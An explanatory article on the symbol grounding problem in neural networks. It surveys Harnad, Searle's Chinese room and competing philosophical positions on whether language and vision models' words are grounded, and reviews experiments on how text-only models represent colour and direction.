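# Symbol Grounding in Neural Networks Trained on Images, Language and Robot Data

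## What is the symbol grounding problem, and how does it apply to neural networks?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols in a system, such as the words a computer program handles, can mean something to the system itself rather than only to the people who read its output. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the question its name and its usual form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He had in mind programs that follow rules people write by hand. The question has come up again with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using data. These networks now write fluent text, describe photographs and steer robot arms. But when a network writes "the cup is on the table", its only training data about cups may have been sentences that people wrote. Symbol grounding is the connection,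 if there is one, between the word "cup" and actual cups that gives the word meaning for the system.

### The dictionary

Harnad uses "symbol" in a narrow sense. A symbol system consists of physical tokens (such as marks on paper, holes in a tape or states of a digital computer) that are combined and recombined according to explicit rules. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, which are arbitrary; the word "cup" doesn't look like a cup. A person must also be able to interpret the whole system consistently, so that the meanings of the parts give the combinations sensible meanings. A thermostat is not a symbol system because, although it behaves in accordance with a rule about temperature, it contains no tokens that represent the rule.

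A person can interpret the tokens as being about horses or hamburgers, but the rules would work the same way if nobody did. Harnad calls the tokens' meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads, like the meaning of the print in a book.

Harnad illustrates this with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In the first version of the example, an adult has to learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone, where each entry explains unknown characters using other unknown characters. Harnad calls this difficult but not hopeless. Cryptologists do something similar with ancient languages, and they succeed because they already have a first language and experience of the world. In the second version, the learner has no language and must acquire Chinese as a first one. Harnad thinks this is impossible because the learner can only go from one symbol to another, without ever reaching what they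 stand for. He considers this version the closer parallel to a purely symbolic model of the mind.

That verdict is an intuition about dictionaries, not a proof. A dictionary is a small and unusual sample of a language. Hundreds of billions of words of ordinary writing contain much more information, such as which things people describe as heavy, edible or next to each other. Experiments can partly answer whether this extra information makes a difference in kind.

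### Searle's room and the robot reply

Harnad took the problem from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked some researchers' claim that programs like one built by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understand stories. The Yale program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story never says whether he did.

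Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, and receives three batches of Chinese writing together with English rules for matching characters by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the characters he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English and answers them equally well, but there he knows what the words mean. Searle has everything a computer has by virtue of running the program, yet he understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding. To the objection that the room as a whole might understand, he answers that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and still not understand Chinese.

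The robot reply is the objection that matters most for grounding. Its proponents concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, but argue that its symbols would become connected to hamburgers if the computer were put in a robot with a camera to see and arms and legs to act. Searle answers that adding causal relations with the outside world already gives up the claim that understanding is only symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out drive the motors. He doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a version in which the camera's output reaches him as binary digits on a ticker tape, which only gives him more work.

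This answer is weaker than the original argument because Searle does everything the computer does in the first room, but in the robot he does only what happens between the camera and the motors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link, which doesn't show that every link would fail. Nobody could specify what the right kind would be.

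Harnad's more exact objection, in *Language Writ Large* (2024), is that Searle could become the chatbot by carrying out its program but could not become the robot. Searle can stand in for a computer because two devices running the same program share every property that comes from running it, even if their hardware differs. Sensing and moving also depend on physical contact with light and objects, so running a program is not enough to reproduce them. If Searle reads only the camera's output, he is one part of the robot, and his failure to understand proves little about the rest, but if he looks at the hamburger himself, he does see it. None of this shows that the robot is conscious, which Harnad treats as a separate question. Even if a robot did everything a person does, how and why it felt anything would remain unexplained.

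### Harnad's proposal: horse, stripes, zebra

In 1990 Harnad sketched a way to give symbols meaning without defining them only through other symbols. He started from two things people do with what they see. They discriminate, by judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how different they are, and they identify, by naming an input's category. A person can tell two horses apart without knowing what a horse is, so the two abilities may need different mechanisms.

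Harnad proposes iconic representations, or icons, for discrimination. These are internal analog copies of the patterns that objects project onto the sense organs, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. The system compares two objects by laying one icon over the other and registering the mismatch. Icons are not enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, as when some views of a horse closely resemble some views of a mule.

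The system therefore has to filter its icons down to the features that reliably separate members of a category from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the output of such a filter a categorical representation. Some of these filters may be innate, but the system has to learn most of them from experience. The category then gets a name, an arbitrary label such as "horse".

At this stage Harnad still denies that the label means anything. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a set of labels that go off in the presence of the right objects is only an "inert taxonomy". Symbols in the full sense appear when the names combine into statements about category membership. Suppose a system has learned from experience to pick out horses and to pick out stripes, and has a name for each. It can now form

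"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

and the new symbol inherits its grounding from the two old ones. Someone who had seen horses and stripes, but never a zebra, could use this description to recognise a zebra on first meeting one. The rest of the vocabulary can then grow through further combinations. The regress of the dictionary stops because the bottom layer of names depends on sensory input and not on other names.

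Zebras are a favourable case because the description covers nearly everything about how a zebra looks. Harnad claims that combining symbols in this way can generate the rest of a natural language, but the zebra example does little to show this for "debt" or "Tuesday". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that the scheme ties words to other representations but leaves open what ties those representations to the world.

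Harnad also acknowledged that he had not described a mechanism for finding the features that distinguish a category. He suggested a neural network, which would receive icons with feedback about their names and adjust its connections until it named them correctly. He would use networks to link names to objects, and symbols for language. He did not think networks could do both, because their internal patterns did not seem to combine and recombine as the parts of a sentence do.

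### From symbols to vectors

The systems Harnad was criticising differ from current ones in how a word gets its role. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed commands about a virtual world of blocks. Winograd decided what "red", "block" and "move" corresponded to, and wrote in facts, such as that two blocks cannot occupy the same place. A neural network instead turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and training sets the numbers according to how people use the word.

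Unlike the letters of "cup", which are arbitrary, the arrangement of these vectors carries information about usage, because words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the symbol grounding problem nevertheless returns in a new form, which they call the vector grounding problem. The vectors summarise statistical relations between words, and a system confined to them seems as cut off from cups and horses as a system confined to symbols. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a preprint from June 2026, similarly asks how, if at all, vector states can be about entities, properties or events in the world.

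Harnad wanted to use neural networks to process sensory input and symbols to handle language, but the first networks to become fluent learned language without any sensory input.

### How the networks work

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers can be treated as coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, where similar tokens are close together.

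The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector for every token and outputs an updated one. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how each layer calculates its output. After training, they stay the same for every input. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than 100 billion of them. Activations are the numbers that a layer produces for a particular input. A pattern of activations is the network's representation of that input, and researchers also call it an embedding when it is a single vector.

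Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes how much weight to give the others and mixes in their content in that proportion. In "from the roof of the cave hung a bat", attention to "cave" can shift the vector for "bat" towards the animal rather than the sports equipment.

Training by prediction sets the parameters. The model reads part of a text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The procedure compares this with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, usually

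loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

Suppose a text reads "a zebra has black and white" and the next word is "stripes". If the model gives "stripes" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms); at 0.5, it is about 0.7. Training changes every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. A model can become very good at predicting "stripes" here without ever receiving a picture of a zebra.

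A text-only language model receives tokens and outputs probabilities for the next token. Repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the input and running the model again produces a sentence. A vision-language model (VLM) trains on images together with text. Most current VLMs receive both and output text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph, but some only score how well a picture and a caption match, and others generate pictures. In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models have become more multimodal since 2023, so a text-only model is now less typical of the field. Text-only models remain useful for testing what language alone can supply.

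A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and often readings of the robot's own joint positions. It outputs movements, such as small changes in the gripper's position, many times during a task. It is the robot's policy, which maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A robot controlled by a VLA is close to the machine described in the robot reply. Searle's answer to that reply also applies, because the network receives camera images as arrays of numbers and sends arrays of numbers to the motors.

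### Looking inside: probes and interventions

Researchers use probes and interventions to study what a network's internal states are about, because fluent output does not establish this and the individual numbers in a vector seldom have a meaning that a person can identify. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from the activations. To find out whether a text-only model carries information about colour, researchers might feed it the names of several hundred objects, record the activations at one layer, train the probe on some of the objects and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, colour can be predicted from the activations. However, the network may not use that information, and if the probe is powerful, its predictions may rely on other clues, such as whether the object is a vegetable. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and observe the output.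 They might remove a component (ablation) or add a direction (steering). If adding the supposed direction for "green" makes the model call a banana green, while a random change of the same size does not, then that direction affects the output. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it tests for a causal effect rather than a correlation. It can still be misleading, because a large enough change may push the network into a state that no real input would produce.

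## What would count as grounding in a neural network?

Probes and interventions can show that a network carries information about colour and uses it to answer questions. Whether that counts as grounding depends on what grounding requires, and researchers disagree about this. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), roughly half of the respondents thought that a model trained only on text could gain some non-trivial understanding of language. Some of the disagreement is factual, such as how much a text-only model learns about objects. The rest would remain even if everyone accepted the same experimental results, because people would still describe those results differently. Writing out each position's premises and asking which ones an experiment could test helps separate the two kinds of disagreement.

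### What the word "grounding" covers

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five uses of the word "grounding". Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state to a particular thing or kind of thing in the world, as "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to perception and bodily action within the same system, so that "football" goes with the movements of kicking, the sight of a pitch and the sound of a ball. Relational grounding connects words to other words, as when someone learns that bachelors are unmarried men. In communicative grounding, two speakers check that they mean the same thing. Epistemic grounding links words to a store of facts, such as the medical rules consulted by MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections.

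Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four kinds link representations to other representations. On their classification, receiving images establishes only some sensorimotor grounding in a vision-language model, though engineers often call such a model grounded simply because it receives them.

An account of grounding must also avoid assuming the meaning it is supposed to explain. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi turned this into an explicit test in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), a review of earlier attempts. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", a designer may not build meanings into a system in advance or supply them from outside later. The system may have sensors, memory and ways of learning, but it must arrive at the meanings itself.

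SHRDLU fails this test because Winograd decided what "red" stood for. Neural networks are harder to judge. People who already knew what red was wrote the text that language models train on, though nobody wrote a definition of "red" into the models. People also write captions for vision-language models and steer the robot arm in many of the demonstrations that robot models learn from. On a strict reading, all these systems fail regardless of any experimental results. But a student who learns the word "uranium" from a teacher also fails for that word, which suggests that the strict reading asks for too much. Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement is similar but narrower. The relations that give a state its content must not themselves involve states that already have meaning. It isn't obvious that their own account of language models meets this requirement, for a reason discussed below.

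### Form alone cannot give meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against text-only models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. The argument runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
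2. The training data of a text-only model contain only the expressions.
3. A learner that receives only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.
4. Therefore a text-only model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. The octopus manages small talk, but they expect it to fail when the other speaker asks about building a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

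The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so they retold the story with an octopus whose replies might never expose it. Their version is harder to refute, but it no longer predicts anything about the messages and relies on the reader's intuition that the octopus means nothing by them. The original story still provides one clear test, described by Piantadosi and Hill (2022) in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. Someone puts several objects in front of the octopus and asks which one is a coconut, which it has to answer even though the telegrams never showed it what a coconut looks like.

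Most replies dispute the claim that one side of a relation reveals nothing about the relation. People who see, handle and talk about things produce writing, and those things affect what they write. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of "Veni, vidi, vici", where the order of the verbs follows the order of the events. Piantadosi and Hill compare a language model to someone who works out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements. Gravity produced those movements, just as people's concepts produced the text. They also cite a 1980 result about dynamical systems, which showed that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to recover the geometry of the many-dimensional motion behind it. A collection of web pages is not obviously a dynamical system, and Piantadosi and Hill conclude only, and cautiously, that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can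 work out from text.

This reply refutes the premise as stated by showing that text contains information about the world and that a learner could recover some of it. But a tree's rings also contain information about past rainfall, and few people would say that the rings mean rain to the tree. Meaning requires something more than information, and the remaining positions differ on what that is.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen propose another solution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises. People can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived either, because they belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. Language models learn from that community's writing and may inherit reference from it. If so, a model's sentence about Peano does refer to him, but perhaps only in the way that a sentence in a printed book does. *Are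 Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models produce meaningful text, and an n-gram model mostly just chooses the next word from counts of short word sequences. If such a simple model can produce meaningful text, then meaningful output can't be what Harnad was asking for, which was meaning for the system itself.

### Meaning comes from relations among concepts

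Piantadosi and Hill question the assumption that meaning depends on reference. They defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts.

1. The meaning of a concept consists largely of its relations to other concepts.
2. Text preserves many of these relations, because people's concepts produced it.
3. Text-only models acquire internal states that stand in similar relations to one another.
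4. Therefore text-only models already have part of the meaning that people's concepts have.

The main example is a postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical one, but none of its features is necessary. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. Ants might use a chemical scent as a stamp. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps, so a list of referents can't fix the concept. The cases share a role. Roughly, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter is delivered. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Other examples have no referent at all. People can reason about where the king of San Francisco would live, even though there is no such king.

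If this is right, whether a model has meanings depends on the relations among its internal states, which researchers have to measure. Knowing that the model was trained on text or only predicts words doesn't settle the question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick similarly concludes that researchers need experiments on a model's representations, and not thought experiments alone, to find out whether they have the structure that grounding should provide.

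The examples show that many words don't need referents of their own, but not that a whole vocabulary could do without any. Piantadosi and Hill also mention an "aphid-sized accordion", which people understand although none exists. But they understand it because they know what aphids and accordions are, just as understanding Harnad's zebra depends on knowing what horses and stripes are. The stamp's role includes letters, and somebody who couldn't recognise a letter would have trouble using the role to find a stamp.

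Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same difficulty with a different argument. Many different networks of concepts are internally coherent, so coherence alone can't explain why a given network fits our world. People in a mirror image of our world would write the same sentences that we do, such as "most people are right-handed", "the heart is slightly left of centre" and "British drivers keep to the left". A system that had only the relations among words could not determine which of the two worlds the sentences described, so nothing would connect its word "left" to one side rather than the other.

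A conceptual role theorist can accept this. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional component of a concept's role, important for some words and absent for others, and they expect images and the ability to act to enrich a model's concepts. In the mirror case, pointing once to somebody's left hand would settle what "left", "right" and every word that depends on them refer to. For ordinary words, researchers can measure how much remains to be settled after training on text by counting how many pairings of word and object a model needs.

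A logical word may get its meaning entirely from how it combines with other symbols. A symbol means AND if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way, and "and" doesn't refer to any object in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Piantadosi and Hill that this kind of structure is probably enough for logical words, but disagree with them about words like "dog".

### Meaning needs the right causes and the right history

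For "dog", Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to a family of theories called teleosemantics, which philosophers developed to explain how states of animal brains can be about things. Their argument has this form:

1. An internal state is about a thing if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.
2. States of text-only models can carry information about the world, because people in contact with the world wrote the text.
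3. Training can select these states because they carry that information, for instance when it rewards true answers.
4. Therefore some states of text-only models can be about the world.

The history is included because it makes error possible, which correlation alone does not. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't misrepresent fire. Some neurons in the visual cortex likewise carry information about edges in the scene. But evolution selected these neurons for detecting edges, so detecting edges is their function, and firing when there is no edge is an error.

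For language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière find such a standard mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage after text prediction. People rank several answers to the same question by criteria such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world and not only on other text, so states that help the model answer truthfully persist through training because of what they track. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction can be enough in narrow domains. A network that predicts legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because such states reduce its errors.

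Images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding on this account. To separate sensory richness from reference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant called a sensorigraph, which millions of people wear from birth and which records everything they sense and every movement they make. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word. This network would connect the word "dog" to the sight, sound and feel of dogs as thoroughly as any system could, but it would only be predicting recordings of other people's encounters with the world. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, which Coelho Mollo and Millière treat as a difference of degree.

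In the 2023 version of their paper, they apply this reasoning to two real systems, CLIP and SayCan. CLIP is a vision-language model that learns to match photographs with captions. They find no stage in its training that rewards it for representing the world correctly, and conclude that it lacks referential grounding. SayCan is a robot system in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which other software carries out. The language model's parameters never change in response to whether the robot finds the apple, so attaching the robot gives the model's words no new connection to apples. The result is different for a simulated agent from 2020. It looked at an unfamiliar object, received the text "This is a dax", and later earned a reward for picking up the dax when told to, so success in the virtual world shaped the states that represent the name.

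The verdict on CLIP is hard to defend. Light from a dog produces the pixels in a photograph of it, and training strengthens a state in CLIP that responds to dogs because that state helps the model choose the right caption. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that this training rewards correct pairings rather than true statements, but the same objection applies to RLHF, which rewards high rankings.

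*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* bases its main objection on this gap. It argues that text prediction produces states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, so neither stage produces states that represent the world. Suppose that most raters think goldfish forget everything after three seconds. If a model says so, they will rank its answer highly, and training will strengthen whatever states produced it. Where raters are right, a state that tracks the facts and a state that tracks opinion lead to the same answers, so training can't select for one over the other. The objection would be much weaker for training that doesn't depend on opinion, as when a model is rewarded for writing a program that runs correctly.

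Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related complaint using the example of a frog. A frog whose detectors respond to shadows instead of flies goes hungry, whereas a language model's success depends on the approval of raters who have their own connection to the world. The requirement of meaning-free relations also causes trouble here, since raters can recognise a true answer only by understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to objections of this sort that people also depend on others, since few have ever been near enriched uranium but their thoughts about it are still about uranium. The comparison is limited, because a person who hears about uranium already knows some metals and heavy things at first hand, while a text-only model has no such starting point. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on other people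 is a substantial difference from the biological case.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a language model can have referential grounding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that it was never meant as such evidence. A neuron can represent an edge without understanding edges, and a language model could represent dogs in the same limited way.

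### Meaning needs a body or experience

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), rank kinds of training by how much of the world they bring in. They call the levels "world scopes". The lowest consists of small, carefully prepared collections of text, and the next of text from the whole internet. The third adds perception, such as images and sound, the fourth adds action in an environment, and the highest adds dealings with other people. Each level supplies something that the ones below it lack. Applied to grounding, the argument is:

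1. Much of what people mean by a word comes from perceiving things, acting on them and dealing with others.
2. People leave much of this out of what they write, because their readers already know it.
3. A network has no other way of acquiring it.
4. Therefore a network without such experience lacks much of what people mean.

Few people write down how tightly to grip a paper cup, or how a full mug tips differently from an empty one, so text plausibly omits some of what people know about cups. It is less clear that a model couldn't recover this knowledge from text, since indirect evidence of it may be spread over many sentences about spills.

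The conclusion also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one is that a network without experience has poorer concepts than people do, which Piantadosi and Hill largely accept. The stronger one is that such a network has no meaning at all. This version has to explain how people can talk about Peano and the Andromeda galaxy, which they have never encountered, and use words like "justice". Its defenders can answer, as Harnad held, that such words depend on others learned from experience. The real test is therefore a system in which no word was learned from experience. Text-only models provide that test, but people can't, because everyone who learns a language has some experience.

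In *Will Multimodal Large Language Models Ever Achieve Deep Understanding of the World?*, Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) argue that grounding depends on the order of a network's experiences as well as their content. Children build complex concepts on simpler ones, but models that combine language with vision or action often learn from enormous datasets in random order. In the researchers' view, this prevents the models from building well-grounded knowledge. They call for continuous sensory data, goal-directed behaviour and learning in real environments.

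The claim about order is the easiest part to test. Researchers could train the same network twice on the same data, once in random order and once from simple to complex, and compare the results. If the two networks had the same abilities and similar representations, the order would have mattered little. The comparison would not show whether either network had the "deep understanding" that Farkaš and colleagues have in mind, unless they specified what a network with that understanding should be able to do.

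The roboticist Luc Steels had already declared the problem solved in *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?* (2008). He based this claim on robots that developed their own words for colours. In each game, two robots looked at the same coloured samples. One picked a sample and named it, and the other pointed to the sample it matched to the word. After each failure they adjusted their words and colour categories, and over many games a population of robots came to share a vocabulary.

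Steels's robots come closer to meeting Taddeo and Floridi's condition than any network that learns from human writing, because nobody gave them the colour words or the categories. But the experimenters chose the game and what counted as winning, and the vocabulary was small and covered things in plain view. The experiments are good evidence that a machine can ground some symbols. They don't bear directly on a model that learned its words from the internet, because those words already had meanings, and the question is whether they keep those meanings when the model uses them.

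### Shared structure does the grounding

The most recent of the five positions starts from a finding about networks that never had any contact with one another. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey comparisons of embeddings from text, images, sound and recordings of brain activity. They conclude that items tend to occupy similar relative positions in all of them, so that "cat" is near "kitten" and far from "truck" whether the network learned from sentences or from photographs. Researchers call the degree of such similarity representational alignment. Ramidi and Scharp argue from it as follows:

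1. Separately trained embeddings of text, images and other data share much of their structure.
2. They do so because things occur together in the world as people experience it, and this causes the corresponding words, pixels and sounds to occur together.
3. Having the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way, is all that grounding takes.
4. Therefore the words that language models produce are grounded.

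They borrow an example from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. Someone describing a hike is likely to mention a mountain, a trail and camping because these go together in the experience of hiking, so the three words end up close together in a language model.

Shared structure alone would not be enough for grounding, because it is too easy to find. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that philosophers have known this since at least 1928. Given enough items, two collections can always be paired off so that some set of relations in one matches the relations in the other, even if the collections have nothing to do with each other. Ramidi and Scharp avoid this problem by requiring that the world cause the pattern, which brings them close to the causal half of Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. But they leave out the other half, selection, and so have no means of explaining error. For example,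 news reports mention sharks together with attacks far more often than swimmers meet sharks that attack them, so a language model will place the words "shark" and "attack" close together. On Ramidi and Scharp's account, it is unclear whether the model has misrepresented sharks or correctly represented what people write about them.

Ramidi and Scharp also suggest that the octopus could find out what the islanders are talking about if it had a camera. It could build an embedding of the images, then try out mappings between this and its embedding of the messages until the two structures fit. Once some words match up, it can use the same mapping to get from the word "coconut" to the image of a coconut, even if it has never seen one. This is an ingenious answer to the test of picking out the coconut, but it requires the camera, and Ramidi and Scharp describe the procedure for an octopus that already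 knows what the vectors in one of the two embeddings refer to. The shared structure can extend reference from images to words, but we still need to explain what makes the images about coconuts, which is the hard part by Taddeo and Floridi's standard.

The position is more modest than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 and which holds that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Ramidi and Scharp read the hypothesis as claiming that the shared structure reveals what is fundamental in the world, and they reject that claim. "Dragon" is near "serpent" and "monster" in English, and its Portuguese counterpart has the same neighbours, even though dragons don't exist. Shared ways of talking about dragons and drawing them are enough to explain the match.

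Ramidi and Scharp also question how much the alignment proves. Different networks use similar training methods, which may push embeddings into similar shapes. Cameras record wavelengths humans can see, and microphones record frequencies humans can hear, so all the data may share a human bias. The data also all comes from Earth, which matters for claims about all possible minds but hardly for whether "cup" is about cups. The worry about training methods is more serious, because it would undermine the first premise. They suggest generating text, images and sound from a simulated world whose structure the researchers know exactly, and checking whether separately trained networks recover it.

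### What each position predicts

All five positions are now compatible with fluent text, so a model's fluency isn't evidence for one over another. Four kinds of measurement are more useful: how many examples a text-only model needs to connect words with pictures, which relations hold among its internal states, whether changing one of those states changes what the model says or does about the corresponding thing, and what training with images or actions adds.

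The same result can support more than one position. Piantadosi and Hill would expect a text-only model to arrange colour words in the way people perceive colours to be arranged, and so would Ramidi and Scharp. Bender and Koller could accept that result and still deny that the model has meanings, because they define meaning by communicative intent. The table therefore lists results that would count for and against each position.

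| Position | What grounding requires | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form alone cannot give meaning (Bender and Koller) | A link between expressions and something outside language, which text cannot supply | A text-only model needs about as many examples to connect words with objects as a model with no language training | A handful of examples is enough, and the model then extends the link correctly to words it had no examples for |
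| Meaning comes from relations among concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | Internal states related to one another as people's concepts are | The relations match people's, and changing one concept changes the model's inferences about related ones | The model answers well, but its internal relations are unlike people's or play no part in its answers |
| Meaning needs the right causes and history (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | States that carry information about a thing, and that training selected for this reason | A state that tracks a thing develops because it improves performance, controls the output, and follows the facts where raters are wrong | The state has no effect on the output, or follows the raters' opinion wherever opinion and fact differ |
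| Meaning needs a body or experience (Bisk and colleagues; Farkaš and colleagues) | Perception, action and social contact, perhaps in a developmental order | Training on action improves knowledge of such things as weight, grip and balance beyond what more text or images can do | Text-only models match models with experience on the same questions, and the order of training makes no difference |
| Shared structure does the grounding (Ramidi and Scharp) | Patterns of co-occurrence that the world caused | Separately trained networks can be matched without paired examples, and the match reflects the known structure of a simulated world | The match disappears when the training methods differ, or appears equally in networks whose data have no common source |

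## What do networks learn about the perceptible world from text alone, and what do images add?

Colour is a good test of how much a network can learn about the perceptible world from text. Reading can't show anyone what red looks like, but psychologists have measured how similar different colours look to people. Researchers can compare those measurements with how a text-only model arranges colour words.

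### How text-only models arrange colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models widely used at the time, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* Fifty-one speakers of American English had given one-word names to 330 standard colour chips. Each chip has coordinates in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space (light to dark, red to green, blue to yellow) in which the distance between two points roughly matches how different the colours look. For each of the 18 most common names, the researchers averaged the coordinates of the chips given that name. They also put each name into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged each model's activations into one vector per name.

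One test, called representational similarity analysis, uses only the similarities between words, not their positions in the model. Eighteen colour names make 153 pairs, which can be ranked from most to least similar both in the model and in CIELAB. Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. BERT's best layer scored 0.24. Like CIELAB, it placed violet near purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black. The agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours among the names.

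The other test was a probe that predicted CIELAB coordinates from the activations. Its score was the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explained, minus the share it explained after the researchers shuffled the colours. BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78.

A τ of 0.24 is far from a full match with human colour space, and much simpler methods score almost as high. fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, reached 0.23 on the first test and 0.72 on the second. Statistics of how often a colour word occurs near other words reached 0.17 and 0.72 at best. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large models encode colour markedly better than such statistics do, but the advantage over fastText is small. Much of the structure is evidently present in which words people use together. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) found that the match with human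 colour space holds for single-word colour names but weakens considerably for subjective or abstract descriptions of colours.

Neither of the 2021 tests establishes that BERT connects the word "red" with the colour red. Rotating the whole arrangement of words would leave every similarity unchanged, and the probe finds the right orientation only because it receives the true coordinates of many colour chips. As in the mirror-world argument, something outside the text has to settle which word goes with which colour. Researchers can measure how much of this outside information a model needs.

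### A few examples and the rotation control

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested text-only models of various sizes, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, on directions and colours. For directions, the model received a small grid of zeros containing a single 1 and had to output the 1's position, for example "left". For colours, it received an RGB code, three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue light, and had to output the colour's name. Patel and Pavlick put some solved examples into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and left the model's parameters unchanged. They then tested it on new cases, including some whose answers were words that none of the examples had used. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest GPT-3 model could often apply such words, for example "right" after examples of "left".

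GPT-3 may have memorised this, because many web pages print RGB codes next to colour names, such as 255, 0, 0 next to red. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole grid or the whole space of colour codes, which gave every word a new position or code but preserved the relations between the words.

Suppose someone rotates a map a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that east is at the top and north is on the left. The model is given examples of "east" and "north" on this map, and then has to name the direction of a mark at the bottom. If it relies on the usual layout of maps, it will answer "south". If it combines the examples with the fact that west is opposite east, it will answer "west", which is correct. The example of "east" is enough for this mark. To name the directions of marks on the left and right, the model also needs the example of "north", because "east" alone would leave open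 whether the map was rotated or mirrored.

As a further control, Patel and Pavlick paired words with positions and codes at random, so that knowing how directions or colours relate to one another would not help a model infer some words from examples of others. The largest model did well in the rotated worlds but much worse in these random ones. It was therefore using relations it had learned from text, and it needed only a few examples to connect them to the positions and codes.

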